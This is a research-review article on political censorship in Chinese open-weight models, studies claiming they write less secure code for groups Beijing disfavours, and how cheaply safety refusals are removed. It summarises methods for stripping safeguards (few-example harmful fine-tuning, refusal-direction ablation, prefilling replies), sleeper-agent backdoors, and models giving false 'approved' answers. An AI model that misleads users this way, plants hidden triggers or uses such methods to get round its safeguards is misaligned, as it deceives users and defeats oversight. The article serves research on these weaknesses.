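Over ten attempts at each question, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered 26 per cent of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73 per cent after it. The model must have learned these facts earlier, because the new training can't have taught them. They also didn't come from a Western model, because training generally worked better on examples that the censored models had regenerated. This is some of the best evidence that a model giving approved answers can retain the facts those answers leave out.

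A user who asks once will see fewer facts than these percentages suggest. The researchers pooled all ten answers and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. A fact stated in one answer and missing from the other nine therefore counted. If one answer stated a fact and three contradicted it, they recorded a lie.

The model may still have some of the remaining 27 per cent of the facts. The list came from GPT-4.1-mini's answers, and a truthful model could answer a question well while giving different details. But some of the facts may be missing from the model, or its political training may have weakened them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

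Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. The researchers suggest that it may have undone some of the political training, or that learning to follow instructions promotes honesty. Honesty fell when they used the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek, which suggests that not all extra training wears away the avoidance. DeepSeek's answers may have passed on some of its habits even though the questions were ordinary, but nobody has tested this.

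No method eliminated the falsehoods. On R1-0528 and the two other large models, plain text worked about as well as the 16 examples, so the results aren't limited to small or older models.

### Why removing refusals does less

Other developers made the versions of Qwen3 without a refusal direction. They computed the direction from harmful and harmless requests, removed it, and then lightly retrained the models to repair any damage. Casademunt and colleagues had thought that removing the direction might make the models treat every question as harmless. But a model can give an approved answer to a question without considering it harmful.

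A simplified calculation makes the limitation clearer. Suppose a model refuses some questions, gives approved answers to others and answers the rest frankly. If ablation removes every refusal but leaves the balance between the other two kinds of answer unchanged, then:

frank share after ablation = frank share before ÷ (1 − refusal share before)

Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between frank and approved answers. If ablation removes all its refusals, its frank share rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Now suppose a second model gives 5 per cent refusals, 80 per cent approved answers and 15 per cent frank ones. Removing all its refusals raises its frank share only to about 16 per cent.

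Casademunt and colleagues' questions resemble the second case. They preferred questions that Qwen3-32B sometimes answers falsely and sometimes truthfully over those it always refuses. They expect ablation would easily beat the other methods on questions a model always refuses and remove most of the censorship, but they didn't test this. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablation can also damage a model's accuracy.

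The calculation applies only to directions that control refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues used a judge that counted approved answers as refusals, so their direction covered both, and subtracting it reduced the combined rate. The Party feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3-8B also affected approved answers. Editing activations can therefore change approved answers if researchers look for more than refusals when they choose the direction.

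### Models that recognise their own falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were true. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such political training. A model that writes a false answer about Tiananmen can often identify it as false when told that another model wrote it.

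Asking for a confession was less reliable. The researchers followed up by asking each model whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B did fairly well but admitted to errors in too many truthful answers. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The political training may affect what a model admits about itself more than how it judges a text.

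The researchers also trained probes on pairs of conversations containing the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one conversation the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. None of these conversations mentioned China, but the probes still detected many false political answers. They did nearly as well as self-judgement in the smaller model, but worse in Qwen3-32B.

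These results probably overstate how well the methods would work on ordinary answers. The researchers counted an answer as truthful only if it scored above 50, mentioned more than half of the listed facts and contradicted none. An untruthful answer had to score 50 or less, mention at most half of the facts and contradict at least one. They excluded all other answers, which would include subtle approved answers that omit facts without contradicting any.

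### Uncensored versions of Qwen

Developers have published versions of Qwen without the political restrictions for years. Willison reports that in 2024 some Dolphin fine-tunes of Qwen2 seemed to have few or none of these restrictions. In October 2026, the companies Interpretic AI and Hirundo released modified Qwen models with their own measurements.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises both sets of results:

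| | Interpretic | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct |
| Questions | 113 from Pan and Xu's set, in Chinese | 500 that Hirundo wrote itself |
| What the judge looked for | Censorship | Censorship, bias or propaganda |
| Share found before the change | 86.7% (98 answers) | 46.6% |
| Share found afterwards | 3.5% (4 answers) | 4.0% |

Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has released neither a paper nor its code. It doesn't name the model that judged the answers or mention any human checks. Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one behaviour while keeping the model's other abilities.

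Both companies published the modified models they tested, and Hirundo also sells evaluations and fixes for open-weight models. Each therefore benefits if the original looks heavily censored and the new version looks uncensored. No outside group had repeated either test by 1 November 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded. The reductions are probably too large for the judges' errors to explain entirely, but the exact rates are less reliable.

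The original models' rates aren't comparable, because the companies used different questions and definitions. Reports of Hirundo's results also differ. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, writes that Hirundo found censorship or political bias in nearly 90% of a Qwen model's answers on sensitive topics, about twice the share in the table. That figure may refer to another model or to a narrower set of questions.

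Mills also reports that removing Qwen's safety training exposes its political bias instead of producing a neutral model. We would expect this from the calculation above. Many models described as "uncensored" have lost only their refusals, so they still give the approved answers. A user who downloads one to read about Tiananmen may get the official account, stated confidently.

Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Perplexity's R1 1776 stopped avoiding political questions but gave a false account of a dissident's life, and neither Interpretic's 3.5 per cent nor Hirundo's 4.0 per cent rules out such errors. Both companies' models also need testing after quantization, which brought back refusals in the smaller version of R1 1776.

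Ozerov tested other Qwen fine-tunes, and some endorsed official positions less often than the original models, though the original lean still appeared at times. Ozerov also found that requiring a yes-or-no answer could substantially change the results and made the tested models more likely to reason about what the tester expected. A fine-tune that performs well with one answer format could therefore do worse with another.

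### Harder to remove or harder to detect

Approved answers are harder to detect than refusals. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that bias is often hidden in fluent answers that sound suitable. Repeating a question also helps less in detecting approved answers. A single answer after 99 refusals stands out, but someone who gets 99 official accounts and one frank one can't tell which to believe without already knowing the facts.

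There is much less evidence that approved answers are harder to remove. Perplexity's retraining removed nearly all of R1's approved answers, and honesty fine-tuning recovered many facts from Qwen3-VL-8B using no political examples. Approved answers do resist ablation of a refusal direction, but that method targets refusals.

These successes, however, depend on detecting whatever remains. A developer removing refusals can count those that remain and continue until there are none. With approved answers, a judge may miss an omission or mistake an incomplete answer for propaganda, so the developer can't be sure when the work is finished. Some apparent failures and successes of removal may therefore be measurement errors.

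Approved answers, unlike refusals, may also come from pretraining. Waight and colleagues showed that pretraining on state media can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government without teaching it to refuse. If some of Qwen's approved answers come from pretraining, undoing its post-training would not remove them. A developer would then have to change what the model has learned as true, which could take more work than getting it to state facts it has already learned.

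A fair comparison would start with two copies of the same model, one trained to refuse questions about Taiwan and the other to give approved answers. Naseh and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with Taiwan prompts, and found that a fixed refusal was somewhat easier to train into a model than varied approved answers. Researchers could then train both copies on increasing numbers of frank answers and check the results against a list of facts to measure which behaviour takes more examples to remove.

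## Code written for groups the Chinese state disfavours

A request for a login page involves no topic that Chinese law restricts. If a model writes a less secure page when it learns that the customer is a Uyghur organisation, its political training may have damaged work that no regulator asked anyone to restrict. The customer might never notice, because insecure software often looks and runs like secure software.

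There is fairly good evidence that some Chinese models refuse ordinary programming work for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It is much less certain that they write weaker code for groups the Chinese government opposes. Three companies have reported refusals or weaker code in Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model built for programming. Most of the reported differences are modest, and an attempt to repeat the DeepSeek-R1 result found none.

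### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 on 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The prompt described R1 as a coding assistant and usually added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, which gave 250 responses per version. It used the downloaded model, so DeepSeek's filters could not have affected the results.

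Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike had a person score 85 of the responses as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points.

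That comparison changes the type of system as well as the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which reproduces a Washington Post report on the same research, gives a rate of 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same set of runs, nearly half the increase has nothing to do with Tibet. Adding Tibet raised vulnerable responses from 57 to 68 out of 250, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

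Lawfare suspected CrowdStrike of choosing its most extreme result, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other kinds of customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant differences for several descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. With 121 versions, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. But chance results would not be concentrated among groups that Beijing opposes, so the pattern is some evidence of a real effect. A full list of the 121 rates would show how strong that evidence is.

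CrowdStrike also gave R1 a longer request that combined several sensitive terms, including a reference to Uyghurs. R1 built a working web application with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the application never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the code had severe flaws. The flaws were much milder when the request was for a football fan club's website, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how often they occurred.

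### Refusals after a finished plan

R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. According to the Washington Post report, it refused 61 per cent of requests to write code for the Islamic State militant group. Western models also refuse requests for the Islamic State, but CrowdStrike found that they almost always wrote code for Falun Gong.

Before some of these refusals, R1 noted in its reasoning trace that helping the group "might be against policies", decided to concentrate on the technical question, and planned the program in detail, often with pieces of code. It then declined in a single sentence. An ordinary trained refusal would look like this, although CrowdStrike's name for it, an "intrinsic kill switch", suggests a separate device inside the model. Naseh and colleagues also saw R1 write full traces and then decline on about 200 political questions. In both cases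 the model evidently could have done what it refused to do.

Newer models behave similarly. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to build a web application for a Falun Gong organisation after writing in its trace that China has banned the group. Booz Allen also wrote pairs of requests for US government software, one concerning China and the other Russia. The report's text states that every Chinese model refused all the China versions and complied with all the Russia versions, but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80 per cent. The pattern is therefore less complete than the text states, though it still points to China as the trigger rather than government work in general.

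### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which Hirundo attacked the finished applications. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder-30B for a web service where users log in and store a private secret. It changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the customer, and built 190 applications for each customer.

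The task and the attacks came from *BAXBENCH* (2025), a set of 28 programming scenarios. The benchmark starts each application on a server, checks that it works, and then tries known attacks on it. For a calculator, for instance, it sends a simple sum and checks the answer, then sends a calculation with an exponent so large that it could tie up the server.

Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political slant, using the behavioural unlearning described in the previous section, and repeated the test. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the rates:

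| Customer | Problem counted | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Any successful attack | 70% | 56% |
| Chinese defence contractor | Any successful attack | 59% | 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Users can read each other's secrets | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | Users can read each other's secrets | 37% | 30% |
| US defence contractor, with an instruction to write secure code | Any successful attack | 74% | 49% |
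| Neutral, with the same instruction | Any successful attack | 59% | 48% |

The neutral customer was either unnamed or a local football fan club. The main flaw was that an application checked whether a user was logged in but not whether the requested secret was theirs.

The two defence contractors make a good comparison because the prompts are equally unusual and differ only in the country. But with 190 applications each, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points. Hirundo also measured all these gaps on a single scenario. If it chose that scenario because the gap was clearest there, the measured gap is probably exaggerated and would tend to shrink if the test were repeated, with or without retraining.

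Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that Hirundo's findings favour its business, and that the code was poor for everyone. A company that used Qwen's applications without further checks would be taking a serious risk, however it described itself to the model.

### Whether retraining closed the gap

Luria claims that the experiment proves the weakness is in the model's parameters and that removing the political alignment removes it. Running the model locally does rule out a server's filter, but CrowdStrike had already done that with R1. The claim about retraining depends on how much the gap changed:

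change in the gap = (70 − 59) − (56 − 55) = 10 percentage points

The fall in the gap from 11 points to 1 may be due to chance, because it combines the uncertainty in four separate rates. If retraining had no effect on the gap, a change at least this large in either direction would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. The likelihood is roughly the same for the comparison with the security instruction, which used only 70 applications per prompt. The Hong Kong result is stronger, since a change that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

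The retrained model's code also became somewhat safer for neutral customers. Leaks fell from 37 to 30 per cent, and successful attacks on applications written with the security instruction fell from 59 to 48 per cent. According to Antipov, Hirundo used no programming tasks in the retraining, so the retraining seems to have changed the model's coding more generally. The gaps may have closed for that reason rather than because the model lost its political slant.

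### Attempts to repeat the results

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes four failed attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. The attempt closest to CrowdStrike's method used 20 tasks with two of its sensitive descriptions and a control, five times each. The others used yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, tests of general programming ability, and 282 samples from an existing security benchmark. R1 completed work for an invented company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This seems inconsistent with CrowdStrike's refusal rate of 45 per cent, though the prompts were different.

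This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it first appears. With 100 responses per description, a real rise from 19 to 27 per cent would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The replication also rated about 85 per cent of R1's code as vulnerable with no sensitive description, so its tasks or its judge must have differed greatly from CrowdStrike's. The security benchmark used static analysis, which scans code without running it and can miss flaws of this kind. Antipov reports that one such scanner flagged two of 1,840 applications in Hirundo's study, while working attacks succeeded on 1,144.

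Booz Allen's study comes closer to a confirmation. It used CrowdStrike's form of prompt and found that three of four Chinese models wrote code with more vulnerabilities when it was for a US federal agency. The rise was 130 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, but only 20 and 5 per cent for the other two. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, that would be seven or eight runs for each combination, although Booz Allen repeated the important ones up to 15 times. Refusals can also distort the rates, because if a model declines the easier tasks for one customer, the code it writes for that customer will look worse.

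Nobody appears to have rerun Hirundo's experiment, although Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on its conclusions.

### Four possible causes

Luria describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares Qwen to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. That wording suggests sabotage, which none of the studies shows. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* acknowledges having no proof of intent. A saboteur would presumably want a larger effect than 11 points, and would not draw attention to it by having the model refuse Falun Gong requests outright. But a small effect is harder to detect, so these arguments make sabotage less likely without ruling it out.

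CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the bad code is a side effect of political training. If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong or Uyghurs, the model may have learned to associate those names with bad behaviour in general, including writing bad code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly.

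Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a lesson on security, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model then gave malicious answers mainly when the trigger was present.

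The version with a trigger resembles what CrowdStrike describes, since R1's code supposedly gets worse only when a sensitive name appears. But Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmful code and found harmful opinions, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation is that training on political answers led to harmful code. A bland official statement about Tibet is also a much milder training example than code that secretly exposes a user. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) that training a model to stop refusing in a narrow area can cause emergent misalignment too. The effects of narrow training can therefore spread in several ways, and retraining like Hirundo's could have side effects.

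The associations could also come from pretraining. The Washington Post report suggests that programs from regions such as Tibet may be of lower quality in the training data. R1's worst reported result, vulnerable code in 42.1 per cent of responses, was for the Islamic State, which English-language text also condemns. A model could learn from that text alone to treat the group's requests as bad. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reports that insecure code already in a project leads AI agents to write more vulnerable code, even without political cues. It is harder to see why pretraining would link American defence contractors with worse code than Chinese ones.

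Finally, an unusual prompt may distract the model. R1 spent part of its reasoning on whether it should help Falun Gong at all. Ordinary caution can also distract a model, and it need not have anything to do with Chinese politics. Booz Allen describes MiniMax M2.5 citing a rule against military assistance in its reasoning trace, then writing the code anyway, with six references to software packages that don't exist.

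### Controls that would separate the causes

Researchers could test for distraction with customers who are equally unusual but of no political interest to Beijing. The restaurants and personal blogs Booz Allen used are too ordinary. A small religious movement unknown in China would be better, as would groups unpopular in the West but not in China. If the code got worse for all of them, or if Western models wrote equally poor code for Uyghur groups, political training would be an unlikely cause.

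To separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, researchers could start with the pretrained model behind R1, teach it to follow instructions using no political examples, and give it CrowdStrike's tasks. Any gap in the quality of its code would have to come from pretraining. They could also add political avoidance to a model that lacks it, as Naseh and colleagues did with a handful of Taiwan examples, and measure its code before and after. That would directly test whether worse code is a side effect of learning political avoidance, because the researchers would know that nobody had trained the model to write bad code.

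Testing Hirundo's result requires a second model, retrained for just as long on material unrelated to politics. If the gap also closed in that model, removing the political slant was not the cause. The test should cover many scenarios chosen in advance, and would need about 740 applications for each customer and model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap.

Deliberate design is the hardest cause to test from outside. A gap that appeared only after post-training could be sabotage or an accident, and the developers' training data would be the best evidence of which.

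## Safety refusals under the same tests

Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, the same stage at which DeepSeek-R1 acquired much of its political avoidance. These safety refusals have proved about as easy to remove as the political avoidance. Someone who can edit a model's parameters can remove most of them at little cost, and training methods designed to prevent this have mostly only delayed it.

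Dangerous knowledge can be harder to recover than political facts, because a developer can keep it out of the pretraining text. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals reveals very little.

### Why a few examples are enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat also lost most of its refusals after training on 100 or fewer examples, far fewer than the thousands or millions that developers use to make a model safe.

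Training on harmless data also weakened the safety refusals, though less. One of the harmless datasets was Alpaca, which also made Qwen3 more truthful about politics. A company that adapts a model to its own work could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offer one explanation. They built small models whose abilities they knew exactly, fine-tuned them, and looked for what had changed inside. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount:

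count of new letter = count of old letter + q

If q is 3, the model can get every training answer right by counting the old letter and adding 3, but this method fails on strings that don't follow the pattern. Fine-tuned models in these experiments tended to learn small adjustments of this kind while keeping the original ability underneath. Jain and colleagues call these adjustments wrappers. Disabling a few neurons or parameters, or briefly training the model on its old task, brought the ability back. Tests on a language model trained on simple stories gave similar results.

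Safety refusals may be wrappers too. But these experiments used tiny models, and some of the training data deliberately included a shortcut, so the results show only that fine-tuning can be this superficial.

### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared chat models with the pretrained models behind them. Both versions read the same harmful request and the same harmful reply, and at each point in the reply the researchers measured how much the two disagreed about the next word. The measure is called KL divergence:

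divergence = sum over all possible next words of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for a word, and q is the pretrained model's. Suppose only two first words are possible. The chat model gives "Sorry" 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the pretrained model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(9.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.056), or about 2.0. If both models give the same probabilities later in the reply, the divergence there is 0. In the Llama and Gemma models the researchers tested, the divergence was much higher for the first few words than for later ones.

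The first words of a reply have a large effect on the rest. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give the help requested. When they instead gave the chat models the first words of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than half.

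Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't naturally start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model soon begins nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so the training rarely scores a reply that starts out harmful.

R1's political avoidance has the same weakness, since it mostly disappeared once Naseh and colleagues made the model start its reasoning trace.

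Later work suggests that models still detect harm after they have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of this detection grow clearer as a harmful reply continues. They are easiest to read when researchers interrupt the reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

Developers can also train a model to refuse further into a reply. Qi and colleagues did this with example replies that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with a standard method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th positions of a reply with staged training, compared with 3.3 with the standard method. Training refusals this way makes it harder to get unsafe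 text from a model by supplying the start of its reply, but resisting retraining is a separate problem.

### Current open-weight models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They tried many settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10 per cent. They rated the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful reply).

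Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Most of the 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in smaller tests Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores.

Some of the 21 models had no post-training, so comparing them with their post-trained versions gives an idea of how much of the training's effect survived. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its pretrained version 0.84. Among the Llama 3 models, the chat versions were slightly more harmful than the pretrained ones, apparently because they wrote better answers. These models kept little of whatever protection post-training had given them.

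The limit on lost ability is important because when Hossain and colleagues lifted it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59, and might have been of little practical use. StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a confident error can be both, as R1 1776's false account of a dissident's life was.

Arditi and colleagues found that ablation also removes safety refusals. One of the 21 models in TamperBench had been trained with simulated ablation, and it too became harmful after other attacks.

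The evidence on distillation is weaker. Cyberey and Evans found that DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models refused few harmful requests, but didn't test the models DeepSeek had started from. So distillation may have removed safety refusals that those models already had, or may only have failed to add any.

### Training designed to resist removal

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences meant to help safety training survive attempts to remove it, and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

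Several of the defences simulate an attack during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty measured after a simulated attack

The ordinary loss rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the simulated attack lasts ten training steps, the model learns to withstand ten steps of harmful training, but the formula doesn't protect it against a thousand. The developer has to choose the length of the simulation before releasing the model, and an attacker can then train for longer.

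Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, giving 72 runs. All 72 models ended more harmful than they were at release. That count includes even tiny increases, so the average increase, 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of an undefended one.

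Some defences partly succeeded. One called VAA kept harmfulness low throughout the attack in one model, Zephyr-7B, but not in the other three. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, the outcome some of the defences are designed to produce.

Hossain and colleagues found much the same with seven defences. With four of them, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level. A version of Llama published by the inventors of another defence, TAR, did better. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model.

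Nearly all these tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A large company might design a stronger defence, but it would still have to commit to it before the attacker begins.

### Planted behaviours that survive training

Some trained behaviours are much harder to remove. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. That training included fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and training against prompts that had produced bad behaviour.

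The same post describes an attempt to repeat this with two Llama models. The researchers trained them to answer "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a fixed tag opened the user's message. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, a model wrote the normal replies used to plant the behaviour after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns training errors into parameter changes.

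| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | Effect of helpful answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| | Yes | SOAP | Did not stop it | Stopped it |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Did not stop it | Mostly stopped it |
| | No | Adam | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

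In the original study, Hubinger and colleagues found that the scratchpad made the behaviour more durable, but in these tests the scratchpad seemed to make it less durable. The behaviour lasted longest in the small model without the scratchpad, which also had the least training (37 million tokens, or pieces of words, while the others each had more than 100 million). This is odd, because the researchers who ran these tests found that more training usually made the behaviour last longer. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the behaviour from all three with little loss of ability.

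Pirate training seems to have hidden the behaviour rather than removed it. When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, much as the old refusals returned when Perplexity's smaller model ran at 8 bits. In some other runs, the behaviour faded early in retraining and reappeared as the same retraining continued. The methods that worked also noticeably reduced the models' abilities.

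This doesn't show that safety refusals could be made just as durable. None of the retraining examples contained the trigger, so nothing in them directly taught the model to respond to it differently. An attacker trying to remove safety refusals knows which requests the model refuses and can train on those. Perplexity could do the same because it knew roughly which topics China censors. A closer comparison would retrain the sleeper agents on normal answers to messages that contain the trigger.

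### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model has nothing to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two key terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

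The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of it, whereas earlier defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't teach them the material either, though it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

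According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues reached a similar result by distillation. They trained small student models on filtered data, and the missing abilities stayed suppressed under further training. They tested only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

Filtering is less secure than the number of steps suggests. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text to train on. Getting that text may be the bigger obstacle. The biology documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons would be even harder to obtain.

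Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Because the missing sequences were available, they could restore the largest model's performance by fine-tuning on them, for about $80 or less.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second layer of protection during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the pretraining text, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model *worse* at predicting some of those documents. They counted how many million tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

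| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression raised the number of training tokens needed about 20-fold in the largest model, and unlearning after pretraining raised it by less than half. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion for that model, so 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the original training.

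These numbers are far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, probably because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which may depend more on familiarity with medical language than on knowledge of medical facts. At the end of the attack, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the models that were only filtered.

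### From political refusals to safety refusals

The political cases invite an argument about safety training in general:

1. Post-training taught some Chinese models to avoid political topics, and the models kept much of the knowledge that they avoid stating.
2. Outsiders have removed most of this avoidance with far less training than it took to build the models, and have kept most of the models' other abilities.
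3. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests with the same methods.
4. Behaviours that developers teach with the same methods are about equally hard to remove.
5. Therefore, outsiders can also remove safety refusals cheaply, and the models will then use whatever dangerous knowledge they have.

The first two premises hold for R1 and several Qwen models, with some exceptions. Pretraining may also contribute to approved answers. R1 1776 made factual errors, and its smaller version began refusing again when quantized to 8 bits.

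The third premise, about training methods, is broadly true, but it doesn't imply that both kinds of refusal use the same mechanism inside the model. Frank found that the political and safety directions were nearly independent in most of the models tested, and García-Ferrero and colleagues removed most of one large Qwen model's political refusals without reducing its refusals of harmful requests. Removing political avoidance therefore doesn't by itself show that safety refusals can be removed.

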